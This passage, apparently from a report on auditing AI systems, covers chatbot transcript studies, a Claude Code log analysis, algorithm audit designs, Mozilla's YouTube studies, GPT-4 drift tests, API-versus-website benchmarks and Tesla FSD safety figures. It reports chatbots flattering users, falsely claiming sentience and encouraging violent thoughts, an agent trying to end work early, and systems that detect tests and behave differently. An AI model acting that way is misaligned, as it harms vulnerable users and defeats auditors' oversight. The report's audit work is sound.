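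Donations can also leave researchers with quite different samples of the products they want to compare. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The study started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and kept 145 after removing very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. This eliminated 80% of the Character.AI transcripts but only 18% of those from Replika. The remaining Character.AI conversations may be good evidence about people discussing their own problems there, but they are a small part of what its users donated.

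Chu and colleagues compared these transcripts with 386 from a controlled study, in which 110 people talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot once a week for four weeks. When users described inner distress, the chatbot in the study was an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical advice. This could be because the systems differ, or because Replika's users chose a companion and decided which conversations to donate, while the other group talked with a chatbot that researchers had set up. They therefore treat such contrasts as differences between datasets, not between the products alone.

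The controlled study gives better evidence of change. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions over the four weeks. The researchers chose the model and its instructions and saw every conversation, so selective donation cannot explain the trend, though changes in what participants talked about might.

Both comparisons also depend on an AI model that labeled each reply. The model was good at recognizing follow-up questions but found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. Its counts therefore make such replies from companion chatbots seem much rarer than they are.

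### People recruited because a chatbot harmed them

Random samples of users are unlikely to include many cases of severe harm, so researchers may have to look for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a public call for volunteers, a support group and journalists. They excluded logs that did not appear to show delusions, were not in English or were in formats that were hard to process.

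The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and had a Gemini model apply them. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with each other (kappa of 0.57 versus 0.61). More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases.

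These logs are strong evidence that chatbots have done these things, including in conversations that ended terribly. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events in the logs, which makes fabrication unlikely. The details could help developers recognize dangerous conversations early.

The study can't be used to estimate how often chatbots lead people into delusions, because its participants were selected for having had them. It also has no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users. The percentages are shares of messages, so a few people who wrote tens of thousands of them could dominate the results.

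Borrowing a comparison group from another study does not work either. Karnam and colleagues judged that ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47% of its messages in the 300 donated histories. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages to people who developed delusions. The lower figure doesn't show that chatbots behaved more responsibly toward those people, because a phrase such as "I'm happy to help" might count as humanlike without being a claim to sentience. A fair comparison would apply Moore and colleagues' published codes to both sets of conversations and match people by how much they used the chatbot.

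Even then, it would be unclear why the conversations Moore and colleagues studied tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to write them and to keep going.

### One engineer's Claude Code logs

Coding agents leave more detailed records than chatbots because they take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, uses Claude models to read and edit files on a user's computer and stores a log of each session there. Users can therefore audit their own use of it from nearly complete records, without relying on what people chose to post.

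In April 2026, many users were complaining that Claude Code had become worse. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the most detailed evidence came from an analysis published on GitHub and attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions between January 30 and April 1. The full text, posted by benvanik as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), shows that the logs came from one engineer's work on four projects and that Claude wrote the analysis.

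| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break something, so reads per edit is a reasonable proxy for careful work, though an agent that already knows the code may not need to read it again. The rise in interruptions suggests that the engineer really was catching more mistakes, but someone growing frustrated may also interrupt sooner.

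Other measures in the analysis are weaker. The engineer wrote a script to catch phrases Claude used to try to end work early, such as "good stopping point." It caught 173 after March 8 and none before. But he added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, and the analysis describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier period, so it may not have been running then. The listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, and neither matches the reported 173. In the Hacker News thread *Issue*, one reader pointed out that another supposed sign of decline was an increase from 6 to 13 events among more than 18,000 prompts.

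The analysis attributed the decline to shallower reasoning. Claude works through a problem in writing before it acts, and Claude Code had begun to hide this text in early March, just as the engineer noticed the trouble. The analysis therefore estimated the amount of reasoning from the length of an encrypted "signature" attached to each block of reasoning. Among 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.97. By this measure, the median length of the reasoning had fallen by two-thirds by late February, before the text was hidden.

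The signature contains the encrypted reasoning, but the readable text that users receive is a summary, according to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*. The estimated change may therefore be in the right direction but the wrong size. Shorter reasoning also isn't necessarily worse.

### What Anthropic's explanation covers

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the text changed only the display and did not reduce the reasoning. He suggested that Claude had probably misread its own logs by treating reasoning missing from them as reasoning that never happened. This is a good objection to the claim that hiding the text caused the decline, but it doesn't explain why signatures had shortened before any text was hidden. Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that. On February 9, with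 the new model Opus 4.6, Claude began setting the length of its own reasoning by default, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium.

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that quality had declined for many users. The company traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model, and reported that its API, which developers use to access the models directly, was unaffected.

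| Change | In effect | Overlap with the engineer's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Last four weeks |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Last week |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | None |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the logs closely match these three causes, but the dates match less well. Reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change. The ratio fell by about another third in March, which the lower effort setting might explain. But the user who analyzed the logs reported in the Hacker News thread having used maximum effort, and if that was true throughout March, a change in the default would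 have made no difference.

The earlier and larger fall needs another explanation. Opus 4.6 and its new way of deciding how long to reason arrived at about the time of the fall, and Anthropic's account does not rule them out as a cause of this engineer's trouble. His own work was also changing. Claude made about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks and about 14,000 in the next three and a half weeks. He may have been moving from exploring the code to writing it, which would lower reads per edit with any model. In early March, he also went from running a few sessions at once to sometimes running ten or more, across ten projects.

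The logs therefore correctly showed that Claude Code was working differently for this engineer, and correctly suggested that users were getting less reasoning by default. They could not show whether the cause was the model, a setting, a bug or the engineer's own projects, because several of these changed within weeks of one another. Even a perfect record of one person's use would have the same problem. To separate the causes, an auditor would have to control the inputs and repeat the same task while changing one setting at a time.

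Logs from many users would still have helped, because the three changes affected people differently. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about Anthropic's findings, had 11 sessions he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones. The deletion bug would have affected much of his work, but someone who finished every task in one sitting would never have encountered it. This may be one reason some users in the Hacker News thread were furious and others had noticed nothing. With pooled logs, outsiders could have tested for the bug by comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that had not, before and after March 26.

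Anthropic also missed the problems at first. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, its own tests did not reproduce the faults, and many of its staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the causes.

Some of the damage would have been nearly impossible to detect from logs. Anthropic discovered that the instruction to keep answers short was harmful by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and rerunning its tests. One test showed a 3% drop. If an update reduced an agent's task completion rate from 70% to 67%, an auditor would need about 3,800 comparable tasks from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

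## Algorithm audits in which outsiders choose the inputs

The engineer who analyzed his Claude Code logs could not tell whether the model, a setting or his own work had changed, partly because he had never given two versions the same task. An auditor with black-box access can make that comparison. The method predates the internet, and economists first used it to test whether landlords and employers discriminated.

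### From paired testers to online platforms

Paired testing checks whether landlords discriminate by race. Two testers with matching incomes, jobs and rental histories apply for the same apartment, and they differ as far as possible only in race. If landlords keep turning away the Black tester and accepting the white one, income cannot be the reason. Even a long list of ordinary Black applicants who were told an apartment was taken would not prove discrimination, because the landlords might have been telling the truth, or the applicants might have had lower incomes or applied later than other people.

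*Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) says that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed such studies in the 1970s. However, two real people always differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that provoke it. Researchers studying employers therefore often send written applications. They prepare equivalent résumés and randomly assign each the name "Emily" or "Lakisha", so that only the name differs systematically.

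Researchers later applied the method to software. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Black-sounding names were 25% more likely than white-sounding ones to bring up Google ads suggesting an arrest record, according to teaching slides by Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed extending the audit study to internet platforms. They noted that algorithm audits differ greatly from the housing studies because they usually target a single named company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords as a group. Targeting one company makes the audit more like investigative reporting and gives the company a reason to resist. It also makes the statistics easier, because thousands of queries can all test the same system.

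An auditor can rarely tell from one bad result what caused it. If YouTube recommends an offensive video to somebody, the cause could be that person's viewing history, another user of the same computer, or a fault that affects millions of users. The auditor has to vary the inputs systematically to distinguish these causes.

### Four ways to supply the inputs

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. Scraping, sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits involve choosing inputs. The other two designs are reading the company's code and surveying its users. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adds audits through an application programming interface (API), a channel a company provides for other people's software to send requests and receive answers.

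| Audit | What goes in | What the auditor records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | A script's requests for web pages or search results | The content the site returns | What the site shows to users with accounts and histories |
| API | A program's requests through the developer channel | Data or answers in a standard format | Whatever the company adds or changes in the consumer product |
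| Sock puppet | The clicks, searches and ratings of invented users | What the platform shows each invented user | How the platform treats real people with years of history |
| Crowdsourced | The actions of real people, either their own or assigned | Their reports, or what a browser extension captures | People who do not volunteer, and often use on phones |

Scraping is a good way to describe what a platform contains. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix web address after another and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 narrow genres. But a scraper does not behave like a customer, and it can stop working whenever the site changes its layout.

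Sock puppets give the auditor more control. To find out whether a video site treats teenagers differently, an auditor can create 200 accounts, randomly assign half of them an age of 15 and half an age of 35, and have all of them watch the same videos. Any consistent difference in recommendations must come from the stated age. The auditor can also study subjects that real people might not want to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty or HIV status. But the results apply to invented users, whose behavior may be simpler than that of real users.

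Sandvig and colleagues point out that fake users can also cause harm by feeding false data into a system that real people rely on, so an auditor should use as few as the question requires. They recall a Columbia University professor who in 2001 sent restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Sandvig and colleagues consider deception acceptable only when the question is important enough.

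They considered crowdsourcing the most promising design. Paid or volunteer testers can each run an assigned search and send in the result, so the auditor controls the input and the searches come from real accounts. If testers instead use the product as usual and report what they see, the audit is closer to passive observation and has the same selection bias.

### What control over the inputs adds

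An auditor who puts the same questions to two versions of a chatbot holds exposure constant, so a change in who uses the chatbot or in what people post can't explain a difference in the results.

Using the same inputs also reduces the number an auditor needs. The 3,800 tasks per version needed to detect a fall in a coding agent's success rate from 70% to 67% assume different tasks before and after the update. Much of that number is needed because some tasks are harder than others. If both versions attempt the same tasks, only those with different outcomes contain information about the change. Let *b* be the share of tasks that the old version completes and the new one fails, and *c* the share for which the reverse is true. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

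tasks needed ≈ 2.8² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 5% and *c* is 2%, the success rate falls by the same three percentage points, but about 610 tasks are enough.

The saving shrinks if the system's answers to the same question vary between runs, because random changes raise both *b* and *c*. An auditor should therefore run the set several times on each version to learn how much the results vary without any update. The auditor also has to start early, since companies often withdraw old versions.

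A fixed set of inputs can't show how often a system fails in ordinary use unless the inputs resemble what people really ask. A developer that knows the questions could also fix the system's answers to them and little else, as Tesla allegedly did with routes in popular videos, so an auditor should keep some questions private. Some systems also detect tests and behave differently during them.

Random assignment supports causal claims because, if chance alone decides which users receive which treatment, the groups will be similar in age, habits and everything else, apart from random variation that the auditor can calculate. Two studies of YouTube by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, show how much difference random assignment makes.

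### Mozilla's volunteers report their regrets

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers in 190 countries installed a browser extension that let them report any video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of the volunteers sent 3,362 reports. The other 96% sent none, but the extension counted how many videos every volunteer watched, which gave Mozilla a measure of exposure that collections of driving clips usually lack.

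When cleaning the data, Mozilla stopped counting the viewing of anyone who had made no report for 56 days, assuming they had forgotten about the extension. It also excluded two people who had filed 231 and 109 reports, since the next most active volunteer had filed 65.

The report's summary states that "the algorithm is the problem" and that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That percentage means little by itself, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time. Recommended videos might therefore make up about 71% of reports even if people regretted them no more often than other videos.

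Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is a better figure because it accounts for how many of each they watched, but the comparison is fair only if they were equally likely to report equally bad videos of both kinds. People may be more willing to complain about a video YouTube recommended than about one they chose themselves.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reported videos against YouTube's own guidelines and judged that 12.2% should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. The reports therefore show that YouTube recommended some videos that broke its rules, and several of these had collected millions of views before YouTube removed them. However, the reviewers considered most of the regretted videos acceptable.

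Mozilla listed selection and reporting bias among the study's limitations and acknowledged that it could not say why YouTube recommended any particular video. The volunteers had reported real experiences, but nobody had varied the inputs to see how the recommendations changed.

### A randomized test of YouTube's buttons

The second study was a narrower experiment to test whether YouTube's options for rejecting a recommendation work. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, a new version of the extension added a button labeled "Stop Recommending" to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers who opted in to one of six groups. For each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback. For the control group, it did nothing. The sixth group had no button, which let Mozilla check whether having one led people to give more feedback.

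The analysis covered 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. They received about 568 million recommendations, and 6,147 participants pressed the button at least once, rejecting 30,314 videos in total. Mozilla then paired rejected videos with videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were similar. Twenty-four research assistants classified 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a machine learning model classified the rest.

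The table combines Tubefilter's (2022) rates with the reductions that Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports. Both cover pairs of videos that the assistants checked. Tubefilter describes the rates as shares of participants, but Mozilla counted pairs.

| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 39% | |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
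| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The control group makes these figures persuasive. Its members also saw a video they disliked and pressed a button, so their later recommendations show what happens when YouTube receives no feedback. Without this comparison, an auditor might have credited the buttons with a decline that would have happened anyway as people moved on to other subjects. The button also looked the same to everyone who had it, so people who were especially annoyed could not choose the strongest option, which they might do on YouTube itself.

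The assistants mostly checked pairs that the model had picked to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, and the published rates are for "high-risk" pairs, so the rates do not describe ordinary viewing. The comparison between buttons is more trustworthy than the rates themselves because Mozilla treated every group alike, but it may understate the buttons' effect. If a button stops YouTube from recommending similar videos, fewer pairs count as high-risk, and a percentage of the remaining pairs does not reflect that drop.

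The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence. If the people who rejected a video were split evenly, each group would have about 1,200 of them, and a few could have produced a large share of the pairs. This casts little doubt on the difference between 39% and 22%, but more on the difference between 39% and 35%. Mozilla reports that calculating the rates per rejected video or per participant did not meaningfully change the findings.

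YouTube objected to the definition of failure. Its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to calling the buttons ineffective, since someone who blocks one cooking channel may still want to see others. But it doesn't change the measured effects, which are causal, unlike anything in the 2021 study. For these volunteers, asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented somewhat less than half of the similar recommendations, and pressing "Dislike" prevented about one in eight.

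### Had ChatGPT got worse?

An auditor who chooses the inputs can still choose badly. In the summer of 2023, many people were complaining that ChatGPT had deteriorated, and *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) appeared to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. One task was to say whether a number, such as 17077, was prime. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

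Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they reported that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called composite numbers prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, even though neither can tell primes from composites.

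The researchers then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March version got most numbers of both kinds right, so it was doing more than guessing. The June score was about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

This was partly because GPT-4 had changed how it responded to instructions. The prompt included the instruction to think step by step. In the paper's example, the March version checked whether 17077 was even, found its square root, listed the primes below that and tested each as a divisor. The June version was less likely to follow the instruction and often just gave an answer.

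Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt, from its capability, which is what it can do with a suitable one. The prime test showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed. To show that it had lost the ability to test for primes, an auditor would have needed to try other wordings and find that none worked. Complaints from people whose old prompts had stopped working could be justified even if GPT-4 was as capable as before.

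The paper's programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that would run as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These marks display the code neatly in a chat window, but they stop it from running if the whole answer is pasted into a program. The test did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. Reading twenty of the answers would have revealed the problem, and an auditor should do this whenever a score changes sharply.

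### Scores from the developer channel

The 2023 comparison used OpenAI's API, as most tests of language models do, because it is cheap and easy to automate. Most people instead use a chatbot on a website or in an app, where the company adds instructions, filters and tools. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects the results.

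Between March and May 2026, researchers sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the websites and the closest matching APIs. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. To make the comparison fair, the researchers turned off memory and personalization, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, and submitted each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to use it. They asked every question five times through both the website and the API.

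All seven systems did better through the API than on the websites, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. They were also more consistent through the API. When a question was asked twice, the answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites. An auditor who tests a website twice should therefore expect about 5% of the answers to switch between right and wrong even if the company changes nothing.

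The gap between API and website scores varied a great deal, so it would not cancel out when an auditor compared versions. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than on the website. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 on the website. Across the nine tests, the rankings from the two channels had an average correlation of only 0.52. An auditor who used the API to compare two similar systems could easily be wrong about which was better for website users.

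Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the websites', but it barely affected the gap in accuracy. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either.

The study could not confirm that each website ran the same model as the matching API, so some of the difference may come from the models. It also used exam-style questions, which may not reveal how the channels differ in long conversations. Even so, outside auditors can't assume that API results apply to a website, because they can't check which model the website runs either. For example, anyone monitoring Claude through the API in the spring of 2026 would have missed Anthropic's three faulty changes to Claude Code, which did not affect the API.

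### Adding a few tests to existing records

Testing through a website is slow, and testing a car on the road is slower. Auditors can save effort by combining existing records with a few new tests where the records are weakest. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) works out where those tests should go.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records from an old driving system, of which 999 show ordinary driving and one shows roadworks. The new system will spend 10% of its time in roadworks, perhaps because it no longer avoids them. The old records contain almost nothing about that 10%, and another thousand like them would hardly help. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch with this sum:

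mismatch = Σ *d*² / *q*

For each combination of situation and action, *d* is the share of time the new system spends there and *q* is that combination's share of the auditor's data. The sum is 1 when the data match the new system's use, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for a combination the new system often visits. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error of the auditor's estimate is at most proportional to this sum divided by the number of records.

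In the example, the old records have a mismatch of 10.8 on situations alone. If the auditor adds 100 tests in which the new system drives as it normally would, about 10 involve roadworks and the mismatch drops to 1.8. If all 100 tests take place in roadworks, it drops to 1.0. The auditor then weights each result by *d*/*q* so the extra roadworks tests do not distort the overall estimate.

A car has to drive into a rare situation rather than appear in the middle of it, so the method is limited to tests that the environment allows. After each batch of tests, it updates its estimate of where the new system goes and uses that estimate to choose the next batch.

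Li and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator built on Waymo's public recordings of real traffic. The existing records showed human drivers. The researchers audited a driving system they had trained, and wanted to estimate its average penalty for leaving the road or hitting something over about eight seconds. The table gives the typical error of that estimate, multiplied by 100, with 1,000 existing records. The records alone gave an error of about 3.8 on this scale.

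| Tests added | Mostly human driving with random actions | The new system driving normally | Tests chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |

With 50 tests, the method's error was 70% lower than the error from using the records alone, and about half the error from simply letting the new system drive. With 200 tests, it had almost no advantage over that simpler approach. In one comparison with only 500 existing records, the simpler approach did slightly better. The method is therefore most useful when the auditor can run only a few tests.

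An outside auditor could not apply Li and colleagues' method directly to a Tesla or a Waymo car, because the auditor would need to control the vehicle during the tests and know how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. They designed the method for checking a system before deployment, when a developer could grant such access.

The principle is still useful to outsiders, particularly with chatbots. An auditor could use donated conversations to estimate what people ask about, then ask most of the new questions about common subjects that have few usable records. Weighting the results by how often each subject comes up would give an estimate of how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use, if the donors' questions resemble everyone else's.

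### Permission to test

Auditors who choose their own inputs usually submit them automatically, which companies' terms of service often forbid. These rules have a legitimate purpose, since they also keep out spammers and people who copy private data. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the chatbot companies, but they warn that other researchers who repeat the study may face legal or practical obstacles.

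A company can also close the researchers' accounts. New York University's Ad Observatory project recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. According to the US consumer organization Consumer Reports, the project found that Facebook's public archive of political ads was missing some ads, and that Facebook did not always disclose who had paid for them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which effectively ended the study. An audit that compares versions of a system is especially vulnerable to this because it needs access for months or years.

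In the United States, auditors have also worried about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access. One of the four researchers behind the 2014 proposal had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They favored crowdsourcing partly for this reason, though they found it absurd that paying a person to act like a program seemed legal when using a program to act like a person was not.

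The risk has since declined. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the act, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court in Washington, DC, concluded that violating a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person with permission to use a database does not violate the act by using it for a forbidden purpose. But Consumer Reports cautions that another court could decide differently on other facts, and that state laws vary. A company can still sue for breach of contract, although US courts have refused to enforce some clauses that prevent people from publishing test results.

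Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content.

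The European Commission has begun to enforce these rules. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because X had obstructed such research. For example, X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping its public data.

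Data that a company supplies may also differ from what its users see. As evidence, Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bekavac and Mayer of the channels that Meta and TikTok provide for researchers. An auditor can check for differences by having volunteers record their screens and looking for the same posts in the company's data.

The act is of limited use to auditors of AI systems. It doesn't cover driving systems, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a large platform or search engine, as Grok is on X. It gives researchers access to records of what a system has already done, but that access doesn't by itself permit them to create many test accounts and choose the system's inputs.

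## Company safety figures and mandatory reports as a cross-check

Tesla and Waymo publish their own safety figures, and US regulators require both companies to report certain crashes. The companies also know how far their cars have driven, which owners' videos and bus cameras rarely show. In principle, their data could settle whether a system has become safer.

### Tesla's dashboard for European regulators

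Tesla's most detailed figures come from its application to sell FSD in Europe. *Article 39*, an online dashboard from 2026, covers nearly 2 billion miles that North American customers drove with FSD between January and October 2025. It includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Its table compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

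| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Miles with FSD (millions) | Rate per million miles with FSD | Rate with manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 1,206 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 201 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 162 | 423 | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 49 | 82 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |

Across all roads, the collision rate is 61% lower with FSD, but owners drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles, so it is important to separate the road types. At the manual rate for each road type, there would have been about 750 major collisions over the FSD miles. There were 382, which is 49% fewer, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

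Differences in driving conditions might explain some of the reduction. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot separate its fleet's miles by traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was, and that the results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment." Suppose a major collision is four times as likely per mile in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or dense traffic. If 30% of manual miles but only 15% of FSD miles were in such conditions, FSD's rate would be 24% lower even if FSD made no difference to safety. The shares would have to be about 40% and 5% to explain the whole reduction. A gap that wide on the same type of road seems unlikely, but a narrower one is quite plausible.

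The dashboard also illustrates the problem with surrogate events. Automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often with FSD than with manual driving, a larger reduction than for major collisions on any type of road. An auditor who counted only these activations would overestimate the reduction in major collisions.

Tesla's European tests provide much weaker evidence. The company's own test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3.8 collisions per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 2 collisions per million miles, including minor ones. At that rate, the test drivers would have had a one in five chance of having no collisions.

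### From seven times safer to about twice

In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Koopman raised more than a dozen objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

The most important is that the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks many safety features that new cars have. A new Tesla would probably crash less often than such a car even if its owner never used FSD. To learn what FSD adds, Koopman compared Teslas using it with Teslas that had active safety features but whose drivers had FSD off. The calculation uses miles per major collision:

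US average: 8.9 million / 1.5 million = 5.9

Teslas with active safety features: 8.9 million / 5 million = 1.8

The 1.5 million is Tesla's estimate for highways, so the first ratio is 5.9 rather than 7. The later dashboard also gives a ratio of 1.8 on highways and about 2 across all roads after adjusting for road type. Most of the advertised advantage therefore comes from comparing new Teslas with older cars.

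Reuters also found, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but its figure for other cars included any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot were ten times safer shrank to about three times. This mismatch does not affect the comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off, because Tesla defines major collisions the same way for both.

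Some of Koopman's objections do affect that comparison. Drivers may use FSD on easier miles, and he cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive in conditions that are dangerous for anyone. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

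If the shorter window excluded 100 major collisions that happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on, then by the dashboard's numbers, counting them would shrink the reduction from 49% to 36%. Eliminating the reduction would take about 370 such collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted.

Koopman also notes that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits crash data, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. If Tesla misses the same share of crashes with FSD on as with it off, the ratio between the two crash rates is still correct. But the comparison with the US average would be biased in Tesla's favor, because federal data on other cars do not depend on a transmitter surviving the crash.

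Koopman reasonably concluded that the November report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that FSD might or might not be more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. The dashboard has since added collision counts and miles for each type of road. Tesla audited these figures with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. They make it harder to believe that owners have more major collisions with FSD on than off, but the size of any benefit remains uncertain.

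Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. On its website, Tesla says it chose the federal data because they most closely match its own definition of a major collision, and concedes that differences in reporting may skew the US average in either direction. It calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid". By that standard, the company should be advertising about two times fewer major collisions. However, its headline figure had risen to nine times fewer by November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla.

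### How Tesla revised its earlier figures

Tesla has also changed its figures after publishing them. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, used archived copies of the company's website to compare its quarterly reports before and after a revision in January 2023. Tesla said it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. The revision lowered its reported crash rates for Autopilot by an average of 3.6%.

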